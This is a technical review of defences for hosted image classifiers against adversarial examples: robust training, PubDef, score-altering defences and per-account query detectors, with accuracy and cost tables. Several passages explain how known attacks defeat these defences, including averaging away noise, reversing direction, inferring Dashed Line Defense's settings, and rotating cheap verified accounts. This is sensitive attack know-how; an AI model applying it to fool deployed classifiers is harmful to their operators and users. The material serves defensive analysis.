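Part of the loss occurs because resistance to attacks learned on training images carries over poorly to new ones. When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy was about 93% on its training images but only 43.51% on test images.

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too much on any one part. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, adding dropout raised a TRADES model's robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. This took no new images, so at least some of the earlier loss of accuracy was avoidable. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where adding dropout to plain adversarial training slightly raised clean accuracy but slightly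 lowered robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues found that with very few training images, adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added training images, the normally trained model became more accurate than the adversarially trained one, at least within the sizes of the datasets they used.

Network size can also affect how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained for robustness. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with a heavy weight on robustness. The smaller one had a clean accuracy of 97.54%, against 99.20% after normal training. The larger one reached 99.59%, slightly above the 99.51% after normal training. The smaller network also labelled only 97.50% of its training images correctly, which suggests that it was too small to learn a rule that was both accurate and robust. MNIST is a very easy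 task, so these results don't show that a large enough network would remove the loss on photographs.

### How accurate the best robust models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its entries are supposed to classify images without randomness and without running a new search for each input, because such features often do little more than mask the gradient. Detectors and randomised defences therefore need separate tests.

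*Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of a CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard from about 2024. The top network has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy. The usual perturbation budget for this leaderboard is 8/255. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used adversarial training at that budget and got 79.57% clean accuracy and 41.93% robust accuracy, so both figures had improved a great deal. Newer models may have improved them further.

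The leading network needed 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Judging by its depth and width, it also needs roughly five times as much computation per image as WideResNet-34-10, a common research network. An undefended WideResNet-34-10 has a clean accuracy of 96.3%, so the best robust model was still about 3 points behind a much smaller ordinary one. The improvement came from more data, a larger network and a new design together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

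The gap was wider on ImageNet. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of ResNet-50, a medium-sized network. The most robust version on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 63.0%, while an undefended one had 80.4%. An operator who keeps a network of this size would therefore lose more than 17 percentage points, though larger networks may lose less.

### Training only against attackers who cannot see the weights

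All these models were trained on white-box attacks, which a hosted model's customers can't run. Training against a weaker attacker might therefore reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs less. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds adversarial examples computed on other, already trained networks. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists an error rate of 7.9% for this method on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. That figure is for an attack with a single gradient step, and the survey's table lists no clean accuracy beside it, so it doesn't show whether the method preserves more accuracy for ordinary users.

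PubDef addresses the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads public models for the same task and computes transfer attacks on them, but does not train a surrogate or run query-based attacks. They model this as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender picks the hosted model's weights.

A small version of the experiment used four public models and one attack method. Four defended models were each trained on adversarial examples from a different public model. A defender who chose among these four at random, in the best proportions, could expect 73.0% accuracy against the best attacker. A single model trained on examples from all four sources scored 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the attack.

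In the finished method, the trainer takes one public model from each of four groups: normally trained models, models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, models trained against ℓ2 attacks, and models trained to cope with corrupted images such as blurred ones. Sitawarin and colleagues used three groups for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, because public ℓ2 models were scarce. The trainer runs PGD on the public models to create altered images, then trains the new model to label both these and the originals correctly. The public models' weights never change, so the trainer can compute the altered images once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training for 50 passes through the training set takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

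The resulting model was tested against 264 transfer attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The table gives accuracy on unaltered inputs, followed by accuracy under the most successful of these attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model with the same network | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
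| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

Defending against this narrower attacker sacrifices clearly less accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and somewhat less on CIFAR-100. The defense also works against attacks that weren't used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and only 1.7 points lower against the worst of the others. On ImageNet, the drop was 7.6 points. The choice of public models matters more than their number. Leaving out the model trained for corrupted images lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while training on all 24 models instead of four added only about one point.

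The accuracy figures under attack are for an attacker who picks the best single combination and uses it for every image. The assumed attacker is allowed more than one input, though, and could try several of the 264 attacks on the same image until one worked. The table doesn't measure the defended model's accuracy in that case, which could be lower. An attacker can also train a private surrogate on the target's answers, as the strongest attacker in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues did. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined, well-funded attacker might get past PubDef in this way. Anyone who obtained PubDef's weights could defeat it with PGD, which reduced its accuracy to 0%.

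Zimmer and Karame tried an approach that takes less compute because it uses no adversarial examples in training. They varied ordinary training settings, especially the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth model, one whose loss changes more abruptly as the input changes. Its gradients differ greatly from those of a typical surrogate, so adversarial examples transfer poorly. But smaller changes to the input are enough to fool a less smooth model, which helps an attacker who can query it.

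Their CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255, show this conflict. Query accuracy is the share of answers that remained correct after the Square attack used up to 500 queries per image.

| Training of a single network | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Query accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate (0.1) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Very low learning rate (0.0001) | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Settings tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
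| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The tuned network lost about as much clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one and was much weaker against both attacks. Its advantage is that it needed less training, with 41 passes through the data instead of an average of 186 with default settings. Combining five networks trained on separate parts of the data worked better, with 87% clean accuracy, 62% against transfer attacks and 44% against Square, but the operator has to run all five for every query. On ImageNet, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and raised accuracy against transfer attacks only from 11% to 20%.

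The ten surrogates in these transfer attacks used default settings. An attacker who suspected the defence could also train surrogates with a low learning rate, and their gradients might then match the hosted model's more closely. Unless tests show that the defence withstands such surrogates, these settings are a weak substitute for PubDef or adversarial training.

### What an operator pays and gets

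All the methods in this section are stateless, so extra accounts don't help the attacker. They also don't reject legitimate queries. They add no delay if the network stays the same size, but the group of five networks and the large networks at the top of RobustBench cost more to run.

Training a model to resist altered inputs makes it give ordinary users more wrong answers. Yang and colleagues warn that a rare class can lose much of its accuracy while overall accuracy hardly changes, so operators should compare each class's accuracy on unaltered inputs before they replace a model.

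The break-even rule in the previous section assumed that a defended model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs. The PubDef tests measured accuracy under transfer attack, r, which can replace that assumption. A defence that lowers clean accuracy by c points breaks even when transfer attacks make up a share c / (c + r) of all queries. On CIFAR-10, that is about one query in 440 for PubDef and one in seven for the adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, it is about one in 36 and one in three.

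If 100 in every million queries are attacks, PubDef on CIFAR-10 is worth using when a successful attack does at least 23 times as much harm as an ordinary error. For the adversarially trained model, the threshold is about 1,600 times.

These estimates leave out query-based attacks, which reverse the ranking of the two models. Under the Square attack with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model kept 67.3% accuracy, though it may not withstand the patient attacker described in the previous section. PubDef's accuracy fell to 8.8%, so it needs a separate defence against repeated queries. When Sitawarin and colleagues added a little random noise to each query, PubDef's accuracy under the same attack rose to 75.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6%.

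## Adding randomness to inputs or changing the scores returned

Random noise can help a model such as PubDef resist the Square attack without moving its decision boundary, because it makes comparisons between one answer and the next unreliable. If a step lowers the score by 0.01 but every score also varies at random by 0.02 or 0.03, the attacker learns very little from the change. Other defences disrupt the same comparison by altering the scores after the model computes them, usually without changing the label.

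### Noise on each query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest version in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. For every query x, the operator adds a fresh random number to each colour value and runs the model once on x + νv, where v is a list of random numbers with standard deviation 1 and ν sets the size of the noise. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a ν of 0.01 typically shifts each one by two or three levels out of 255.

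The attacker takes a trial step of size μ in a direction u and wants to know how the margin f changes, which is f(x + μu) − f(x). With the defence in place, the attacker instead gets

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

The two noise terms differ, so they don't cancel. The result mostly reflects the attacker's step if the noise size ν is much smaller than the step size μ, and mostly reflects the noise if ν is much larger.

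For attacks that estimate slopes, Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the size of the noise and μ is the size of the attacker's step. The bound is about six times its noise-free value when the noise equals the step, and about 65 times when the noise is five times the step. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that an upper bound doesn't tell a defender the minimum number of queries an attack needs.

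Experiments better support the role of the ratio. When ν and μ were both 0.01, Qin and colleagues found that NES, an attack that estimates slopes from random directions, almost never failed. An attacker can therefore respond to noise by taking larger steps, but only up to a point, because a slope measured over a long distance is a poor guide to the slope nearby. Raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. *Output Randomization* (2021), which adds noise to the model's output, reports a similar trade-off for the ZOO attack on MNIST. Larger steps slightly helped the attack against the defended network but made it much less successful against the undefended one.

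The defender wants ν to exceed μ, but noise also makes ordinary pictures harder to classify. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, measured the drop in clean accuracy on four networks. It was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points with a ν of 0.01, and 0.5 to 4.0 points with a ν of 0.02. Qin and colleagues recommend briefly retraining the model on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. They also added noise to an adversarially trained model and report up to 23.1% higher robust accuracy under the Square attack, with no loss of clean accuracy.

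### Random cropping and noise inside the network

Random cropping works on the same principle. The operator cuts a slightly different region out of each picture before classifying it, so the scores of two neighbouring queries differ for reasons unrelated to the attacker's step. Changes large enough to hide that step can also remove details the model needs. BaRT's random transformations had this problem, and Qin and colleagues list another random-transformation defence among those that significantly reduced accuracy.

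The operator can also add the noise later. Randomized Feature Defense adds it to the values that pass between the network's layers, and Boundary Defense adds it to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues compared these options on a CIFAR-10 network with 95.5% clean accuracy. The attacker had up to 10,000 queries per image and a fairly large perturbation budget of 12.75/255. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence.

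| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Success rate of Square | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 2.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.8 points | 89.8% | 3.0% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 3.4 points | 79.0% | 4.5% |
| Noise inside the network | 0.6 points | 70.9% | 2.7% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 points | 66.2% | 2.6% |

Noise on the logits looks best here, but on a second CIFAR-10 network the Square attack still succeeded against it 95.5% of the time. The best setting for noise inside the network ranged from 0.35 to 3.0 across the four networks, so an operator has to tune it for each model rather than copy a level from a published table.

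### What averaging costs the attacker

An attacker can reduce random noise by sending the same query many times and averaging the answers. Suppose each reported score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attacker's step changes the true score by 0.001. The difference between two single answers then has an error of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028, which is 28 times the change the attacker wants to detect. Averaging n answers to each query divides this error by √n, so noise and signal are level when

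√2 × 0.02 / √n = 0.001, which gives n = 800

With averaging, one comparison takes 1,600 queries instead of two and gives the right direction about 84% of the time, up from 51%. An attack with 300 comparisons would need 480,000 queries instead of 600.

The number of repeats grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the change in the score. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries, but an attacker whose larger step changes the score by 0.01 needs only 8 repeats. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) suggests estimating the total number of queries by multiplying the number an attack needs without noise by a factor calculated for the noise level. Randomness therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not stop someone who can make that many.

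Real attacks can succeed with much less averaging, because they don't need every comparison to be right. Dashtbani and colleagues let the Square attack take up to 1,000 steps and averaged ten answers at each step. Its success rate rose from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise with ν = 0.01, and from 56.5% to 69.9% against noise on the logits. An operator could make exact repeats useless by always adding the same noise to the same picture, but the attacker could still average over pictures that differ by one colour level.

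### Reversing the trend in the scores

A defence that alters scores by a fixed rule adds no noise for an attacker to average away. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed one that leaves almost every label unchanged. AAA divides the margin between the two highest logits into intervals, 6 units wide by default, and sets a target margin that rises as the true margin falls within each interval. In the linear version, true margins of 5, 3 and 1 become target margins of 1, 3 and 5. An attacker who is making progress therefore sees the margin rise and turns back. The target margin stays above zero, so the label should not change.

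AAA is also designed to keep the model's confidence realistic. It estimates a well-calibrated probability for the top label, then searches for scores that come close to both this probability and the target margin. These two aims can conflict, so the scores users receive are a compromise. For example, a target margin of 1 allows a top probability of at most 73%, while a true margin of 5 can correspond to 99%.

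A CIFAR-10 network had 80.59% accuracy under the Square attack with 2,500 queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. The full tests covered six score-based attacks and eight models.

These results depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. An attacker who knows the linear version is in use can look for rising margins instead of falling ones. AAA therefore also has a sine version, in which the reported margin alternately follows and reverses the true trend. Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both defeated it with an attack that changes direction whenever it gets stuck. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, this change raised Square's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115, so the defence still slowed them down.

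The sine version reduced average calibration error from 2.7% to 2.2%, which supports the claim that AAA can improve calibration. But it can still rank individual pictures in the wrong order. A picture with a true margin of 5 can appear less certain than one with a true margin of 1, which matters to a user who sorts pictures by confidence.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers in both directions. It also divides the margin into intervals 6 units wide. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, the reported margin is one of

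1.8 + 0.7L (upper line) or 1.8 − 0.3L (lower line)

The rule switches between the lines every 0.12 units, so true margins of 3.06, 2.94 and 2.82 are reported as 0.88, 3.86 and 0.95. An attacker who looks for falling margins gets stuck at 3.06, because every smaller true margin in the interval is reported as higher than 0.88. An attacker who looks for rising margins moves to 2.94 and gets stuck there.

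Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often an ordinary attack with unlimited queries can succeed against a version of the defense that picks the line at random. If no step changes the true margin by more than 0.5 and the attack starts from a margin of at least 6, it succeeds with probability at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. If steps can change the margin by up to 2, the limit rises to 25%. They advise against this random version because an attacker can find both possible values by repeating a query a few times.

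Their experiments used the fixed version on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended model classified correctly. The Square attack was limited to 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of about 13/255. The table gives accuracy on one of three networks under the ordinary attack, an attack that reverses direction when stuck, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse picture to avoid staying stuck.

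| Defence | Ordinary Square | With reversals | With annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA, linear version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, sine version | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

The model's lowest accuracy under attack with Dashed Line Defense is 60.9%, well above the lowest with the other defences. Dashed Line Defense also changes no labels, while the input noise made the model misclassify 4.2% of these pictures before any attack. But the annealing attack that produced the 60.9% is weak, since it left even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the defence would withstand a strong attack designed for it.

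The two formulas suggest that such an attack exists. Within an interval, the upper line stays at or above 1.8 and the lower line at or below it, so a reported margin of 0.88 can come only from the lower line and a true margin of about 3.06. Anyone who knew the settings could recover the true margin from a single answer. Fu and colleagues' argument that the attacker can't tell which line an answer comes from holds only while the settings are secret, and none of their attacks tests it. An operator can replace the published settings with private ones, but the defence then depends on keeping a few numbers secret from people who can collect as many answers as they like.

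### Multiplying the scores by a random factor

Random Logit Scaling, proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number m, drawn anew for each query. The ratio between any two probabilities p and q becomes (p/q)^m, so the order of the labels stays the same. Suppose the model gives "dog" 80%, "cat" 15% and "fox" 5%. The reported confidence in "dog" is 59% with m = 0.5, 96% with m = 2, and over 99.9% with m = 5.

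They tested six score-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing m from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, Square's success rate fell from 100% to 43.1% on a CIFAR-10 network and to 48.5% on an ImageNet network. NES still succeeded on 73.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy did not change.

The scores lose most of their meaning. With the wider range, m is above 5 in more than 99% of queries, so the model reports almost complete certainty nearly every time. A model whose confidence was always 100% would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, and this model's calibration error was 4.48%, compared with an error rate of 4.47% on unaltered images. Dashtbani and colleagues found that the scores changed less on average than under input noise. But networks like this are already nearly certain about most CIFAR-10 pictures, so the large changes fall on the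 few doubtful ones, where users most need an accurate score.

Averaging also works against this defence. With ten repeats per step, Square's success rate against the wider range rose only from 36.3% to 42.5%, but it reached 75.7% in a further test with 25 repeats. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeats can remove the effect of the randomness.

They didn't test an attack that may need fewer queries. The random factor changes the size of the gaps between logits but not their proportions. In the example, the gap between "dog" and "cat" is 60% of the gap between "dog" and "fox" for every value of m. An attacker who knows the rule could follow that proportion without averaging, at least if the interface returns enough decimal places.

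### Gradient confusion

The operator has the model's weights and can compute the gradient that a score-based attacker is trying to estimate. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use this gradient to choose misleading scores. For each query, their method searches for nearby probabilities that imply a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. The search can change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total, and a final step restores the original label if it has changed. On ImageNet, the method adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time. The method adds about 15% to the model's response time.

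The tests used Square and three other score-based attacks, with at most 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, gradient confusion cut Square's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% under AAA and 47.3% under Random Logit Scaling. On an ImageNet transformer (a different type of network), gradient confusion cut it from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%. Gradient confusion did not reduce clean accuracy in either test.

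Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images, and reversing direction when stuck succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than the ordinary Square attack, which succeeded on 33.8%. Averaging could hardly have helped, because the defence always gives the same answer to the same query, so repeats only use up the query limit. The tests therefore don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who plans around it.

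Their measurements also suggest that the scores still contain useful information. Over 100 steps of the Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the implied slope and the true one was about 25 to 28 degrees. Their analysis puts the chance of a misleading comparison from a small random step at roughly this angle divided by 180, or about 15%. An attacker with more queries could use the other 85% of comparisons.

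Users receive heavily altered scores. On ImageNet, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, so an average of 29 percentage points moved from some labels to others. This was the largest average change among the five defences compared; AAA averaged 0.28 and Random Logit Scaling 0.33. It also exceeds the method's own limit of 0.5, probably because later steps rescale the scores. Javeri and colleagues did not report calibration error.

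### Attacks that don't need the scores

A defence that changes only scores has no effect on a label-only attack, because the attacker can ignore the scores and search for the decision boundary, which the defence doesn't move. Chen, Huang and colleagues reply that such attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based ones. That slows an attacker, but one with time or many accounts may still be able to make that many queries. Transfer attacks don't need them, because an adversarial example computed on another model gets the same wrong label with or without the defence.

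Some attacks also succeed almost by chance. The successful Square attacks against gradient confusion on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, too few for the scores to have guided them much. At a perturbation budget of 12.75/255, a few random patterns are evidently enough to fool the model on many images. Altering the scores can't prevent this, and an attacker who restarts from new random patterns would probably succeed on more images.

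Input noise can change the label of an image near the decision boundary, so it also interferes with label-only attacks, although attackers can average out the noise there too. Ordinary users get some extra wrong labels, and the same picture can get different answers at different times.

### Whether to return scores at all

These defences reject no honest queries, and opening more accounts doesn't weaken them. Apart from gradient confusion, they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model. The methods that preserve labels also meet the first condition if it is measured by clean accuracy, which stays the same. But clean accuracy doesn't measure changes to the confidence scores, which some users rely on. Suppose a clinic sends every picture with less than 90% confidence to a doctor. If Random Logit Scaling draws m from 0.5 to 10, the 80% picture from the earlier example would not be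 sent to a doctor about nine times out of ten.

Operators should compare any score-altering defence with the simpler option of returning only the label. This also deprives score-based attackers of the information they use, adds no overhead and gives nobody a misleading score. Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion both distort scores for users who need them, and it is hard to see what either adds for users who don't. The case for AAA is strongest when users need scores, because its scores can be better calibrated on average, but it also has the clearest record of failure against attackers who know its rule for altering them.

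For a service that must return usable scores, a small amount of noise on top of a robustly trained model is easier to justify. Its drawbacks are lower clean accuracy and higher calibration error, which the operator can measure before deployment, and it doesn't depend on a secret rule. The operator should test it with at least 25 repeats per step, since the weakness of Random Logit Scaling was much less visible with ten. Noise also works better if the operator monitors traffic. It forces the attacker to send many more queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues point out that this makes the attack easier to detect.

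## Banning accounts, and what happens when an attacker has many

Noise makes an attack take more queries, but this helps the operator only if they act on the extra queries, for example by closing the account that sends them. Chen and colleagues built the first detector for this purpose in 2019. How well it protects a model depends on how many accounts an attack uses up and how much each one costs. Newer measurements of both are much less favourable to the operator than the original ones.

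### How the first detector works

The detector keeps a separate history for each account and handles every query in four steps:

1. A small neural network called an encoder turns the picture into a vector, here a list of 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike should get vectors that are close together.
2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account whose vectors are nearest to the new one, and averages the 50 distances.
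3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector treats the query as part of an attack. The operator closes the account, and the detector deletes its history.
4. Otherwise the user gets the model's answer, and the new vector joins the history.

Comparing pixels directly would be simpler but easier to evade. Adding 0.05 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture makes it only slightly brighter, but moves it by an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √3072, or 2.77. A pixel-based version of the detector would have a threshold of about 5.07, so this barely visible change covers more than half of it. The encoder learns to ignore such changes. Its training minimises

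‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the vectors of a picture and a shifted, rotated or brightened copy of it, while e₃ and e₄ are the vectors of two different pictures. The first term pulls e₁ and e₂ together, and the second pushes e₃ and e₄ apart until the distance between them reaches √10, or about 3.2.

An operator that stores vectors also doesn't have to keep customers' pictures, and the vectors take up little space. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a customer sent Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, the vectors would fill 5.5 GB, which cost about 14 cents a month to store at the time.

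They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, or about 50, if they arrived in random order. This false positive rate is for one long stream of varied pictures, and they acknowledge that a real service may need a lower one. If that rate held for the service in the earlier example, which receives a million queries a day, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms daily, each of which could close an honest customer's account. The service would close the security camera's account at about the fifty-first frame.

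### How many accounts the first tests used up

Chen and colleagues tested attackers who saw only the model's labels and usually aimed for a specific wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). They let each attack run to the end and counted the detections, since each one would have got an account banned. Dividing the queries by the detections gives the average number of queries an account would have lasted.

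| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts used up | Queries per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

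The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it cannot flag an account before the 51st query. It caught the unmodified attacks at that point, and random brightness changes did not delay detection.

The learned disguise comes from a second network, trained to make each query look as different as possible without changing its label. This disguise made an account last almost three times as long. The encoder adds protection, since the detector caught this attack 97 times with it and would have caught it only 12 times by comparing pixels. The surrogate attack used up even fewer accounts, but it seldom worked, and it aimed only for the next most likely label.

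By Chen and colleagues' count, the best attack they found uses up 97 accounts. The attacker can also infer from a ban that the last query was too similar to earlier ones, which could help in training a better disguise. The operator can hide this by delaying bans slightly, but each account could then send up to 10% more queries, and the attack would use up about 88 accounts.

They also estimate how much time and money an attacker with only one account would need, assuming the attacker knows when the next query would trigger an alarm. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times for the history to expire, which takes more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by submitting harmless pictures. That takes about 970,000 queries and costs roughly $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, compared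 with $20 without the defence.

Neither estimate holds for an attacker with a pool of accounts. Someone who stops using each account after 50 queries never gets banned, and can reuse the accounts once their histories expire. A pool large enough for one attack could then produce an adversarial example every 100 hours, or about 87 a year, without any new accounts.

To defend against transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues combined the detector with the ensemble adversarial training described earlier. This reduced the success rate of one simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. But the model's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, so the combined defence loses a detector's main advantage.

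### From 97 accounts to between 2 and 21

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested the same detector on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, several of them newer. The attacker did not disguise the queries and continued from another account after each ban. The table gives averages.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Success rate | Queries | Accounts |
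|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 98% | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 100% | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| NES | Scores | A chosen label | 100% | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | Label only | A chosen label | 100% | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | A chosen label | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

An attacker can make about 50 queries from each account before the detector can react, so the number of accounts needed is roughly the number of queries divided by 50. NES takes 861 queries, and 861 / 50 = 17.2, which rounds up to 18 accounts. The rule is approximate because the table averages many attacks. HopSkipJump's 1,063 queries would need 22 accounts by this rule, but the reported average is 21.

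The attacks needed fewer queries in the later study, partly because Feng and colleagues gave the attacker easier conditions. The detector had not become worse. NES took 325,200 queries in 2019, when it had to estimate the scores from labels, and 861 when it could read them. The Boundary attack had an easier goal than in 2019, and Feng and colleagues measured the label-only attacks' changes by ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞. Returning only labels still takes away the attacker's easiest option, but SurFree used no scores and needed only three accounts.

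The figures also include about 50 queries and one account that the attacker used to identify the type of defence. Excluding this test, the Square attack took only about 17 queries on average. It would usually have finished on its first account, before the detector could have flagged anything, so even a perfectly enforced limit of one account per person would not have stopped it.

### Why the operator can't simply lower the 50

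Comparing each query with fewer neighbours would catch attacks earlier. With 10 neighbours instead of 50, an attack of 861 queries would need about 86 accounts. But honest people also send a few similar pictures, so they could be flagged too.

Suppose a customer uploads three nearly identical photographs of a dog along with many unrelated pictures. The third photograph is 0.3 and 0.4 away from the first two and about 3 away from everything else. With 50 neighbours, the average distance is (0.3 + 0.4 + 48 × 3) / 50, or about 2.9. This is above the threshold of 1.44 that Feng and colleagues used, so the detector accepts the photograph. With two neighbours, the average is only 0.35, and the customer loses the account.

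The average distance to the nearest 10 pictures can never exceed the average distance to the nearest 50, so at a fixed threshold, using fewer neighbours can only increase false alarms. The operator can lower the threshold to compensate, but an attacker can then escape detection with smaller changes between queries. Chen and colleagues found that the threshold giving a false positive rate of 0.1% rose steeply up to about 50 neighbours and then levelled off, so they chose 50. Feng and colleagues agree that using far fewer neighbours would drastically increase false positives.

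Rejecting a suspicious query would harm honest users less than closing their accounts, but it would let an attacker keep using the same account. Feng and colleagues tested a detector of this kind for industrial malware. It turns program files into grids of numbers and compares each query with the 11 nearest earlier ones from the same account. The unmodified SurFree attack succeeded in 91% of attempts without triggering any rejections. When the attacks were modified to use rejections to work out how different their queries had to be, five of the six succeeded at least 97% of the time, after 455 to 3,924 queries on average.

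### What the accounts cost

Many websites ask new users to confirm a phone number by entering a code from a text message. Sellers with large stocks of SIM cards offer to receive these codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

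The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) lists average prices from the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index. A verification costs more for WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89), where other users can see the phone number, than for Amazon ($0.12), LinkedIn ($0.11), Facebook ($0.08) and Shopify ($0.08), where they can't. A methodology text for the index, on a site that may not be official, gives a typical price of about 50 cents.

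At these prices, an attack on the per-account detector costs very little:

| Attack | Accounts | At $0.08 each | At $1.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | $0.16 | $2.04 |
| NES, with scores | 18 | $1.44 | $18.36 |
| HopSkipJump | 21 | $1.68 | $21.42 |
| NES with learned disguise, 2019 | 97 | $7.76 | $98.94 |

If the service charges $1.50 per thousand queries, the queries add about $1.29 to the cost of the NES attack with scores, bringing the total to roughly $3 to $20.

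None of the platforms in The Star's list is an AI service, so these figures are only a guide. An AI service doesn't show customers' phone numbers to one another, so the price is probably nearer to Facebook's than to WhatsApp's. Verification is only part of the cost of an account, because the attacker may also need different internet addresses and email accounts, and will need a payment card if the service asks for one. But if new customers get free queries, extra accounts can save the attacker money.

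Accounts would have to be far more expensive to deter someone with much to gain. For the NES attack with 18 accounts to cost $1,000, each account would have to cost about $56, more than fifty times the price of a WhatsApp verification. For the Square attack with two accounts, each would have to cost $500, which few honest customers would pay to try a service.

### Many accounts in attempts to copy a model

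There is evidence that people open many accounts at AI services. In February 2026, Anthropic reported finding fraudulent accounts used for distillation, which means training another model on the answers of Anthropic's model. The case shows that sign-up checks at a large AI company did not keep such accounts out. Because it involved copying a model rather than making adversarial examples, it does not show that anyone has used such accounts to get around a detector of near-copies.

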